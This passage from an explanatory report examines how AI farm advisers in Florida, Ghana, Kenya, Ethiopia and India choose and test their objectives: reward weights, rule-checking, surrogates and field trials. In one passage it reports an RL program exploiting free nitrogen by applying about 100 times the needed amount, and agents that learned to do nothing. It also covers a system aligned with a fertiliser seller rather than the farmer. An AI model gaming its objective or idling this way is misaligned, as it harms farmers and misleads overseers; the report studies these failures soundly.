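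reward = w₁ × yield − w₂ × nitrogen − w₃ × irrigation − w₄ × nitrate leaching

The researchers used different weights to train programs on maize in Florida. The table gives results per hectare, with profit at the normal price of nitrogen in every row. Leaching is the amount of nitrate that water washes below the roots.

| Reward | Nitrogen | Leaching | Yield | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (local production guide) | 360 kg | 213 kg | 10,772 kg | $984 |
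| Profit | 200 kg | 36 kg | 10,852 kg | $1,425 |
| Profit, with nitrogen free | 19,920 kg | 6,205 kg | 10,865 kg | About −$14,000 |
| Profit-like, with a leaching penalty | 200 kg | 39 kg | 10,926 kg | $1,417 |

When nitrogen was free, the program applied about 100 times as much for almost the same yield, because its objective did not penalize the excess. The total was equivalent to applying the largest daily dose it could choose, 160 kilograms, for about 125 days.

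The leaching penalty, by contrast, made almost no difference. The price of nitrogen had already led the profit-maximizing program to use less of it, which prevented most of the leaching. The penalty would probably matter more where governments subsidize fertilizer heavily. A team should check whether a new term changes the advice before claiming that the term protects the environment.

Someone also has to choose the weights, and weights that suit one region's prices often don't suit another's. *CropGym* (2021) uses a weight of about 1 kilogram of grain per kilogram of fertilizer, which matches Dutch prices. *AgriManager* (Gui, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses 3.5 kilograms of grain per kilogram of nitrogen. On the example maize field from the discussion of yield targets, a kilogram of nitrogen costs as much as 10 kilograms of grain. A weight of 3.5 there raises the recommended dose from 50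 to 82.5 kilograms and costs the farmer $26 per hectare. The Dutch weight costs her $51 per hectare, nearly as much as ignoring the price of nitrogen.

Some rewards mix a weighted sum with limits. *Optimizing Nitrogen Management with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Crop Simulations* (2022) adds a penalty once total nitrogen passes a threshold. Gui and colleagues have a water-saving reward that penalizes low yields:

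reward = y − 0.1i − 4 × max(0, 0.8 − y)² − 2 × max(0, i − 1)²

Here y is yield as a share of a reference yield, and i is irrigation as a share of a reference amount. A program that uses no water and gets half the reference yield scores 0.14. One that uses 60 percent of the reference amount of water and gets 85 percent of the reference yield scores 0.79. Without the yield penalty, the first program would score 0.5, and penalizing water use more heavily could make it outscore the second.

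Gui and colleagues also trained a small language model that takes its goal from a written prompt. After training on yield alone, it did well on profit, water and nutrient goals given only in the prompt, as long as it wrote out its reasoning before each decision. The crops were simulated, but the result suggests that a service could use each farmer's own weighting of the goals without training a separate model for each farmer.

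### Written rules in Ghana's Pezego system

Advice services built on language models often state their goals in words. *Pezego-HITL* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes one such service, Pezego, a pest-control service that researchers have tested in Ghana. One model drafts the advice under instructions to follow the doses and safety precautions in official documents and to recommend only chemicals listed there. A second model checks the draft against pesticide registrations, safe doses and regional bans, and sends it back if it breaks a rule. An extension officer can then correct the draft before the farmer sees it.

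The team judges the system on four goals: obeying the rules, giving complete and usable advice, answering quickly, and saving officers' time. An answer passes on the rules only if it obeys all of them. The usefulness score is a simple average over items such as the dose, dilution and safety instructions. Neither score includes the farmer's income or her soil, so advice to use a legal, correctly described spray that she can't afford could get full marks.

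In 1,240 simulated cases, the full system followed every rule 94 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for the language model alone. Another language model judged compliance. On real reports from training sessions, it had missed 3 of the 19 drafts that officers substantially corrected, so the 94 percent may be slightly too high. Officers accepted the other 116 drafts. Most of their corrections concerned pesticide names and doses, which suggests that the rules cover the right dangers.

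The system reuses approved answers to save time. It looks for an earlier case with the same crop, pest and growth stage, and a similar location and description of the damage. In the simulation, it found a match for about 60 percent of questions. The matching doesn't consider money or labor, so an officer's advice that was good for a farmer with $50 can go to a neighbor with $5.

Trying to save officers' time also carries a risk. Li and colleagues count each edit as a penalty, but officers might make fewer edits because the drafts are better or because they have stopped reading them carefully. The officers surveyed support about 1,500 farmers each on average.

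A team can add a goal to a written policy in one sentence, but the wording then hides how much weight the goal gets. Suppose a spray costs $20 and saves $60 of maize, while picking off the caterpillars costs $5 of labor and saves $40. A model told to recommend "the cheapest effective treatment" will probably suggest picking, while one told to recommend "the most effective affordable treatment" will probably suggest the spray to anyone with $20. The team can find the weight by varying the prices and noting when the advice changes.

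### Who sets the weights

If nobody chooses the weights, the system uses the programmer's defaults. Businesses may also influence them. Farmerline, a Ghanaian company with an AI advice service, has corporate partners that use its call center for training farmers, selling inputs and buying crops, according to GSMA's *Agronomic advisory enhanced by AI*. A partner that sells fertilizer has an interest in how much weight the advice gives to yield. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) defines misalignment relative to the person or people a system acts for, so a system can be aligned with such a partner but misaligned with the farmer.

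Different parties should set different weights. Farmers can weigh profit against safety and free time, while researchers estimate what soil nutrients are worth to later harvests. A public authority should set the limits on banned pesticides and water pollution, because the people at risk include neighbors who never used the service.

A score that combines several goals can hide value judgments in its weights. A team that wants to recommend A can do so by setting w at 0.2, and few farmers or funders would notice. Li and colleagues avoid part of this problem by reporting how often officers edit drafts and how much they change, instead of combining the two in a "single subjective scalar". But using a single goal is also a value judgment, since it gives everything else a weight of zero. The better remedy is to publish the weights and the points at which the advice changes, such as 0.3 and 0.96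 in the example.

Another objection is that extra goals make a system too cautious to help. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, in the extreme case where a machine might do unlimited damage to something its objective omits, the only way to guarantee no loss is to switch it off immediately. They get useful results only by assuming that the machine doesn't destroy things for no gain.

Something similar happens in simulators even without extra goals. When Tao and colleagues limited their program to information a farmer could realistically collect, it learned to apply no fertilizer or water. They fixed this by training it to copy a program with full information. The language model that Gui and colleagues trained also often ended up doing almost nothing when inputs cost money and it didn't reason first. This is probably because inputs cost money immediately but bring a benefit only at harvest.

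If the system gives no advice, the farmer will carry on with what she already does, which may be worse than a plan that misses the limits. Suppose her current practice loses $10 in the worst seasons and 20 kilograms of nutrients a year. A plan that loses $2 and 16 kilograms would fail both limits in the example, but both losses are smaller than her current ones. If no plan meets the limits, the system should offer the best one that improves on her current practice and tell her which limits it misses.

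## Testing the chosen goal in the field and after release

A decision rule can balance profit, risk and soil sensibly and still leave farmers no better off if its estimates are wrong or few families can follow its advice. A team can test for this in four stages, starting with the cheapest. The stages roughly match the four levels of the Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026).

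| Stage | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Offline answer checks | Wrong doses, banned chemicals, advice that ignores prices | Whether farmers follow the advice |
| Observed use | Who uses the service, where they give up and why | What they would have earned without it |
| Randomized trial on welfare | The average effect on income, food and work | Small effects, later effects, and changes that hit both groups |
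| Monitoring after release | Harm from new versions, and slow soil decline | The cause of a change, unless there is a comparison group |

### Offline checks and observed use

The playbook suggests starting with 30 to 50 test questions that have ideal answers, and at least one measure of safety. Collis and colleagues have published such question sets for smallholder farming. A set that small catches common errors but often misses rare ones. If one answer in 100 contains a dangerous dose, there is a 61 percent chance that 50 random questions will turn up none. Reducing that chance to 5 percent takes about 300 questions.

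Offline checks also judge advice by the goal their designers chose. *Agri-SAGE* (2026) describes a maize adviser for the Indian state of Karnataka. Its developers run its recommendations through a crop simulator with ten years of weather data and compare the yields with those from the official growing schedule. This can catch advice that fails in dry years, but advice that beats the official yield with twice the fertilizer would pass. A team can subtract the cost of inputs from the value of the simulated harvest, and ask the adviser about the same plot at two fertilizer prices to see whether the dose changes. The spray that was too expensive for Pethe's Kenyan farmer would also pass an offline check unless the test question stated her budget.

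Watching real users reveals problems that test questions miss. The Center for Global Development's *Continuous Improvement Through Evaluation*, an article co-written by Digital Green's chief executive, gives examples from Farmer.Chat, which it says reaches about 1.6 million farmers in six countries. Sign-up completion improved by 21 percent when the team dropped a long registration process. Queries rose by 31 percent when one phone company waived data charges, so the cost had probably been keeping some farmers away. Users who opened visual stories stayed longer, but the article acknowledges that they may have been confused.

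About seven in ten users in a Kenyan survey said they had acted on the app's advice. That survey covered only users, as did the 450 interviews behind the satisfaction scores from 60 Decibels, so it can't show what users would have done without the app.

### Why trials fall back on proxies

A randomized trial needs enough farmers to tell a real effect from chance. The rule of thumb from the discussion of engagement, with a more exact multiplier, is:

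farmers per group ≈ 15.7 × (standard deviation ÷ effect)²

The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 is the usual threshold for statistical significance and 0.84 corresponds to an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. To detect a 4 percent effect on yield, a trial needs about 2,450 farmers per group if the standard deviation of yields is 50 percent of the mean. To detect a 4 percent effect on profit, it needs about 22,050 per group if the standard deviation of profits is 150 percent of the mean. At $9.30 per interview, the cost in an Indian trial described below, surveying both groups once costs about $46,000 for yield and $410,000 for profit.

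Profit isn't always much harder to study than yield. If costs are two-thirds of revenue and stay fixed, a 4 percent larger harvest raises profit by 12 percent, and a study again needs only 2,450 farmers per group to detect that increase. The much larger sample is necessary when the advice raises costs along with the harvest, which is also when yield is a poor proxy for profit.

Surveying the same households repeatedly reduces the sample needed. If a household's profits in any two seasons have a correlation of 0.3, averaging four seasons cuts the sample from 22,050 to about 10,500 per group, but it requires more interviews in total and takes longer. Many researchers lack the budget or time for this, so they make knowledge or adoption their main outcome.

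### Satellite yield estimates in Gujarat

Satellites might make yields cheaper to measure. *Using Satellites and Phones to Evaluate and Promote Agricultural Technology Adoption* (Cole, Harigaya and colleagues, 2025) tested this during a trial of fertilizer advice for cotton farmers in Gujarat, India. The figures below come from an earlier manuscript (Cole, Killeen and colleagues, 2023).

All 1,585 farmers had access to PxD's general phone advice. A random half also received soil test results for their own plot, printed guides, and calls recommending doses from a model designed to maximize profit. Over the season, these farmers reported using 15 percent more urea and about four times as much potash, and their doses moved closer to the recommended ones. Yet their reported yields rose by 0.1 percent, with a confidence interval from −8.2 to +8.4 percent.

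A team that judged the service by adoption would have called it a success. The yield data don't prove that it failed. A PxD agronomist estimated that the changes in fertilizer use might raise yields by 3 to 4 percent, too little for the trial to detect, and rainfall was poor that year.

To estimate yields from space, the researchers calculated an index of plant greenness for each plot and fitted a line that converts it into kilograms of cotton. The usual method, ordinary least squares, picks the line with the smallest squared prediction errors. Haze and neighboring fields add noise to the index, which makes this line too flat. The flatter line pulls every estimate toward the average, which shrinks the estimated difference between the two groups.

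In Gujarat, the usual line converted one unit of greenness into about 4,000 kilograms per hectare. The researchers also tried two-stage least squares, which gave over 10,000 kilograms. This method uses only the variation in greenness that rainfall and planting dates explain, so it leaves out most of the noise. The usual method aims for accurate prediction, which is the wrong goal for measuring a program's effect, because it would understate a real gain in yield by more than half.

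The correction also removed the apparent reduction in sample size. To have a 90 percent chance of detecting a 5 percent gain, a trial would need over 12,000 farmers with reported yields, about 3,500 with the usual satellite method, and over 15,500 with the corrected one. Satellites are more useful when farmers drop out of surveys at different rates in the two groups. Allowing for even the small difference in dropout in this trial would raise the sample for reported yields to over 34,000. Mapping a plot cost about $3.20, roughly as much as a short survey about yield, but a mapped plot needs no further visits in later years.

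### When an early measure can stand in for a later one

A surrogate is an early measurement that researchers use to predict a program's effect on a later outcome. First-season fertilizer use, for example, might stand in for income three years later. The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict condition for this in 1989:

W ⊥ Y | S, X

Here W is whether a farmer received the program, Y is later income, S is the surrogate and X is what researchers knew about the farmer beforehand. The condition requires that among farmers with the same S and X, those who received the program have the same distribution of later incomes as those who didn't. It fails if the program affects income other than through the surrogate. It can also fail if something unmeasured, such as a farmer's determination, affects both the surrogate and income.

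*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several early measures into one prediction of the later outcome, using an older dataset that contains both. The method requires two more conditions. The new trial must assign the program at random, or as good as at random given X. The relationship between the early measures and the outcome must also be the same in the new trial as in the older dataset, a condition called comparability.

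Suppose an older survey found that each extra 100 kilograms of maize was associated with $18 more income three years later, and each extra recommended practice with $5 more. If new advice raises harvests by 50 kilograms and adds 0.4 practices per farmer, the predicted income gain is $9 + $2 = $11. But if following the advice also costs the family $15 in lost wages, the true effect is a loss of $4, and Prentice's condition fails. If maize was unusually expensive during the older survey, comparability fails.

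Athey and colleagues prove that researchers can't test these conditions with a trial that never measures the later outcome. They checked the method on nine years of data from a California job-training program. Results from the first six quarters gave a good estimate of the long-run effect on employment at one site, with a standard error 35 percent smaller. They propose a library of surrogates that have worked in several studies. For farm advice, such a library would have to come from trials that follow households for years, and it would need separate surrogates for soil.

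### How optimizing a surrogate breaks it

Goodhart's law applies to surrogates too. In an example from Athey and colleagues, clicks on online advertisements predict purchases while the ads are informative, but clickbait raises clicks without making anyone want the product. Adding a second measure, such as time spent on the seller's website, reduces the problem. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how hidden differences between users can also mislead a team, so that short-term engagement rises while long-term retention falls.

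A surrogate score can correlate strongly with income and still lead a system to give harmful advice. *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that translates easily to farming. In the farming version, good land raises both a farmer's surrogate score and her income by 10 units, while the advice raises her score by 1 and lowers her income by 1. If half the farmers have good land, a random half get the advice, and other variation has a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between score and income is 0.94. A system that maximized the score would give every farmer the advice, which would lower each farmer's income by 1 unit.

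A surrogate can also fail when every farmer would benefit from a field visit but the team can't visit them all. Suppose half the farms have cash, and a visit to one of them raises fertilizer use by 4 kilograms and income by $2. On the other half, a visit raises fertilizer use by 3 kilograms and income by $3. If the team can visit only half the farms and picks them by the expected rise in fertilizer use, it raises farmers' income by $2 per visit. Picking farms at random would raise income by an average of $2.50 per visit.

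Testing more versions raises the risk of choosing one that scores well on the proxy without helping farmers. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) explains that if very large errors in the proxy are common enough compared with large real gains, stronger selection first stops helping and then does harm. Suppose one message in 100 doubles listening time by confusing farmers. A team that tests five messages has about a 5 percent chance of including such a message. If software writes and tests 500, the chance is over 99 percent, and a confusing message will probably score highest.

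### The chatbot trials in Kenya and Ethiopia

Two randomized trials of Farmer.Chat are under way, and neither has published results. The table summarizes their registry entries: *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* for Kenya and the AEA RCT Registry's *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* (2026).

| | Kenya | Ethiopia |
|---|---|---|
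| Sample | 3,000 observations in 600 villages, Nakuru County | About 2,600 farmers and 317 field agents in 317 villages, Oromia region |
| Groups | App, motivational video, both, or neither | Agents trained on the app, agents trained and encouraged to sign up farmers, or neither |
| Primary outcomes | Use of advice, knowledge and adoption, agency | Use of the app, knowledge, confidence, adoption, productivity |
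| Secondary outcomes | Productivity, income, consumption, food security | Food security, food consumption, views of the app, aspirations |
| Soil, risk or family labor | Not listed | Not listed |
| End date | March 2027 | January 2028 |

The Ethiopian trial has an 80 percent chance of detecting a 21 percent rise in farm revenue, which implies a standard deviation of about 118 percent of the mean. If the researchers find no change in revenue, the true effect could still be a gain or loss of about 15 percent. The trial could therefore miss an effect as small as that of the phone service in Odisha, which raised profit from rice by only about 4 percent.

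The sample also gives less precision than the same number of unrelated farmers would, because farmers in the same village share weather and markets. By the formula above, detecting an effect of 0.18 standard deviations requires about 485 unrelated farmers per group. This trial has about 880 per group for the same precision.

An April 2026 amendment on the AEA RCT Registry splits the 300 Kenyan villages with the app into three equal groups. Digital Green will sign up more farmers in one group, the researchers will hold feedback sessions in another, and the third will get nothing further. Comparing the groups could show whether either addition helps, but the amendment adds no welfare outcome.

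J-PAL's *LLM-Powered Digital Advisory Services for Agripreneurs and Smallholders* describes a third study, a pilot of a WhatsApp chatbot in Kenya that runs until January 2027. The pilot assigns the chatbot at the level of agripreneurs, local businesspeople who sell inputs and give advice. One partner, OCP Kenya, belongs to a fertilizer group, so the researchers should measure farmers' net revenue, not only their fertilizer purchases. The Nigerian trial does test risk information, but all of its households have the chatbot.

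The Farmer.Chat researchers could fill much of the gap cheaply by asking about days of family work in the busiest weeks and animals sold after a bad harvest, and by testing the soil of a few hundred households.

### Measuring after release

By the time a two-year trial ends, farmers may be using a much newer version of the chatbot. IDinsight's *Adapting evaluation strategies in the era of generative AI* therefore recommends a cycle in which a team runs an impact evaluation, improves the product with A/B tests that use proxies where necessary, and evaluates again once the product, its users or the world have changed enough. A new objective should count as enough of a change, even if the language model stays the same.

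The Center for Global Development recommends labeling each version and keeping a hold-out group. A team could keep a random 5 percent of villages on the old version for two years, choosing whole villages because neighbors share advice. Corrections to dangerous errors should still reach everyone at once. Comparing these villages with the rest measures only the effect of the updates. To measure the effect of the whole service, the team can introduce it to new villages in random order.

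After each main harvest, the team might interview 3,000 households in each group about their income. If the standard deviation of profit is 150 percent of the mean, the team could detect a change in profit of about 11 percent with one round of interviews, or about 7.5 percent with four. That is enough to detect serious damage, but not a steady loss of 3 percent.

Signs of distress are easier to detect. If 10 percent of households normally sell a breeding animal or borrow to buy food, about 1,800 households per group are enough to detect a rise to 13 percent. The team should also examine results separately for women and for families without savings, because average gains can hide harm to such groups, as the Center for Global Development warns.

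The team should retest soil on the same plots, in the same month and at the same laboratory. Suppose soil carbon differs between plots by 30 percent and a single test is off by 10 percent. With 200 plots, the error in the estimated change is about 1 percent if the team retests the same plots, and about 3 percent if it picks new ones each time. Farmers may take special care of a plot they know someone is watching, so testing a few new plots each round is a useful check.

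Surveys can miss rare disasters, so farmers also need a free phone line and a person who can suspend a recommendation the same day. The number of complaints is a poor measure of harm, since it may rise simply because more farmers know about the line, and some farmers will blame a failed crop on the weather when the advice was at fault.

The team should write its stopping rules before release, when nobody yet has a success to defend. For example, it could decide that a gain below $5 per household each season would be too small to justify expansion, even if use has risen for two seasons.

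| Confidence interval for the effect on income | Action |
|---|---|
| +$6 to +$20 | Keep expanding |
| −$12 to +$20 | Pause expansion and survey more households |
| −$12 to +$3 | Stop expanding and change the objective |
| −$20 to −$2 | Go back to the old version, or suspend the service if it caused the loss |

Checking every season raises the risk of a false alarm. If each check has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, five independent checks have a 23 percent chance of at least one. A 1 percent threshold cuts this to about 5 percent but makes real harm easier to miss. The Center for Global Development argues that too much caution early on could stifle innovation, and favors strict safeguards once harm appears. That is reasonable for the wording of a message, but families can't easily undo a land sale or the loss of topsoil, so a team should act on weaker evidence of such harms.

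### When a whole region follows the same advice

Trials compare farmers who have a service with farmers who don't, so they miss anything that affects both groups, such as the price of the crop.

Suppose every farmer in a remote region harvests 1,000 kilograms of maize and sells it at $0.25 a kilogram, for $250. Half of them then follow new advice and harvest 1,100 kilograms at no extra cost. The region now has 5 percent more maize. If the extra supply lowers the price by 10 percent, to $0.225, farmers with the advice earn $247.50 and the others earn $225. Comparing the two groups in a trial would show a gain of $22.50 from the advice, although both groups earn less than before.

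The lower price still helps families who buy maize. Where traders can easily move grain in and out of the region, the trial's result is about right. A team can check for a price effect by recording prices in markets with many users and in similar markets with few.

A better test varies how many farmers get the service in each market area. The team might offer it in 20 percent of villages in some areas and 80 percent in others, then compare farmers without the service between the two groups of areas. The Kenyan experiment with storage loans detected price effects in a similar way. The new sign-ups in the Farmer.Chat trial are less suitable for this test because villages in one county probably share many markets.

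Giving many farmers the same advice can also strain the supply of labor and inputs. If everyone plants in the same week, wages rise and families without cash can't hire help. If everyone buys the same fertilizer, the nearest shop may run out. Heavy use of one pesticide can breed resistant pests, which then spread to farms that never used it.

Mistakes also become more dangerous when many villages rely on one system. If 1,000 villages have separate advisers, each with a 5 percent chance per year of getting the planting date badly wrong, about 50 villages lose their crop in a typical year and their neighbors can help. If all of them rely on one system with the same 5 percent chance, no village loses its crop to bad advice in most years, but about one year in 20 all 1,000 do. The average loss is the same, and a two-season trial has about a 90 percent chance of missing a bad year. A team can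 reduce this risk by releasing new advice in a few districts first, recommending more than one seed variety, and spreading out planting dates where the weather allows.
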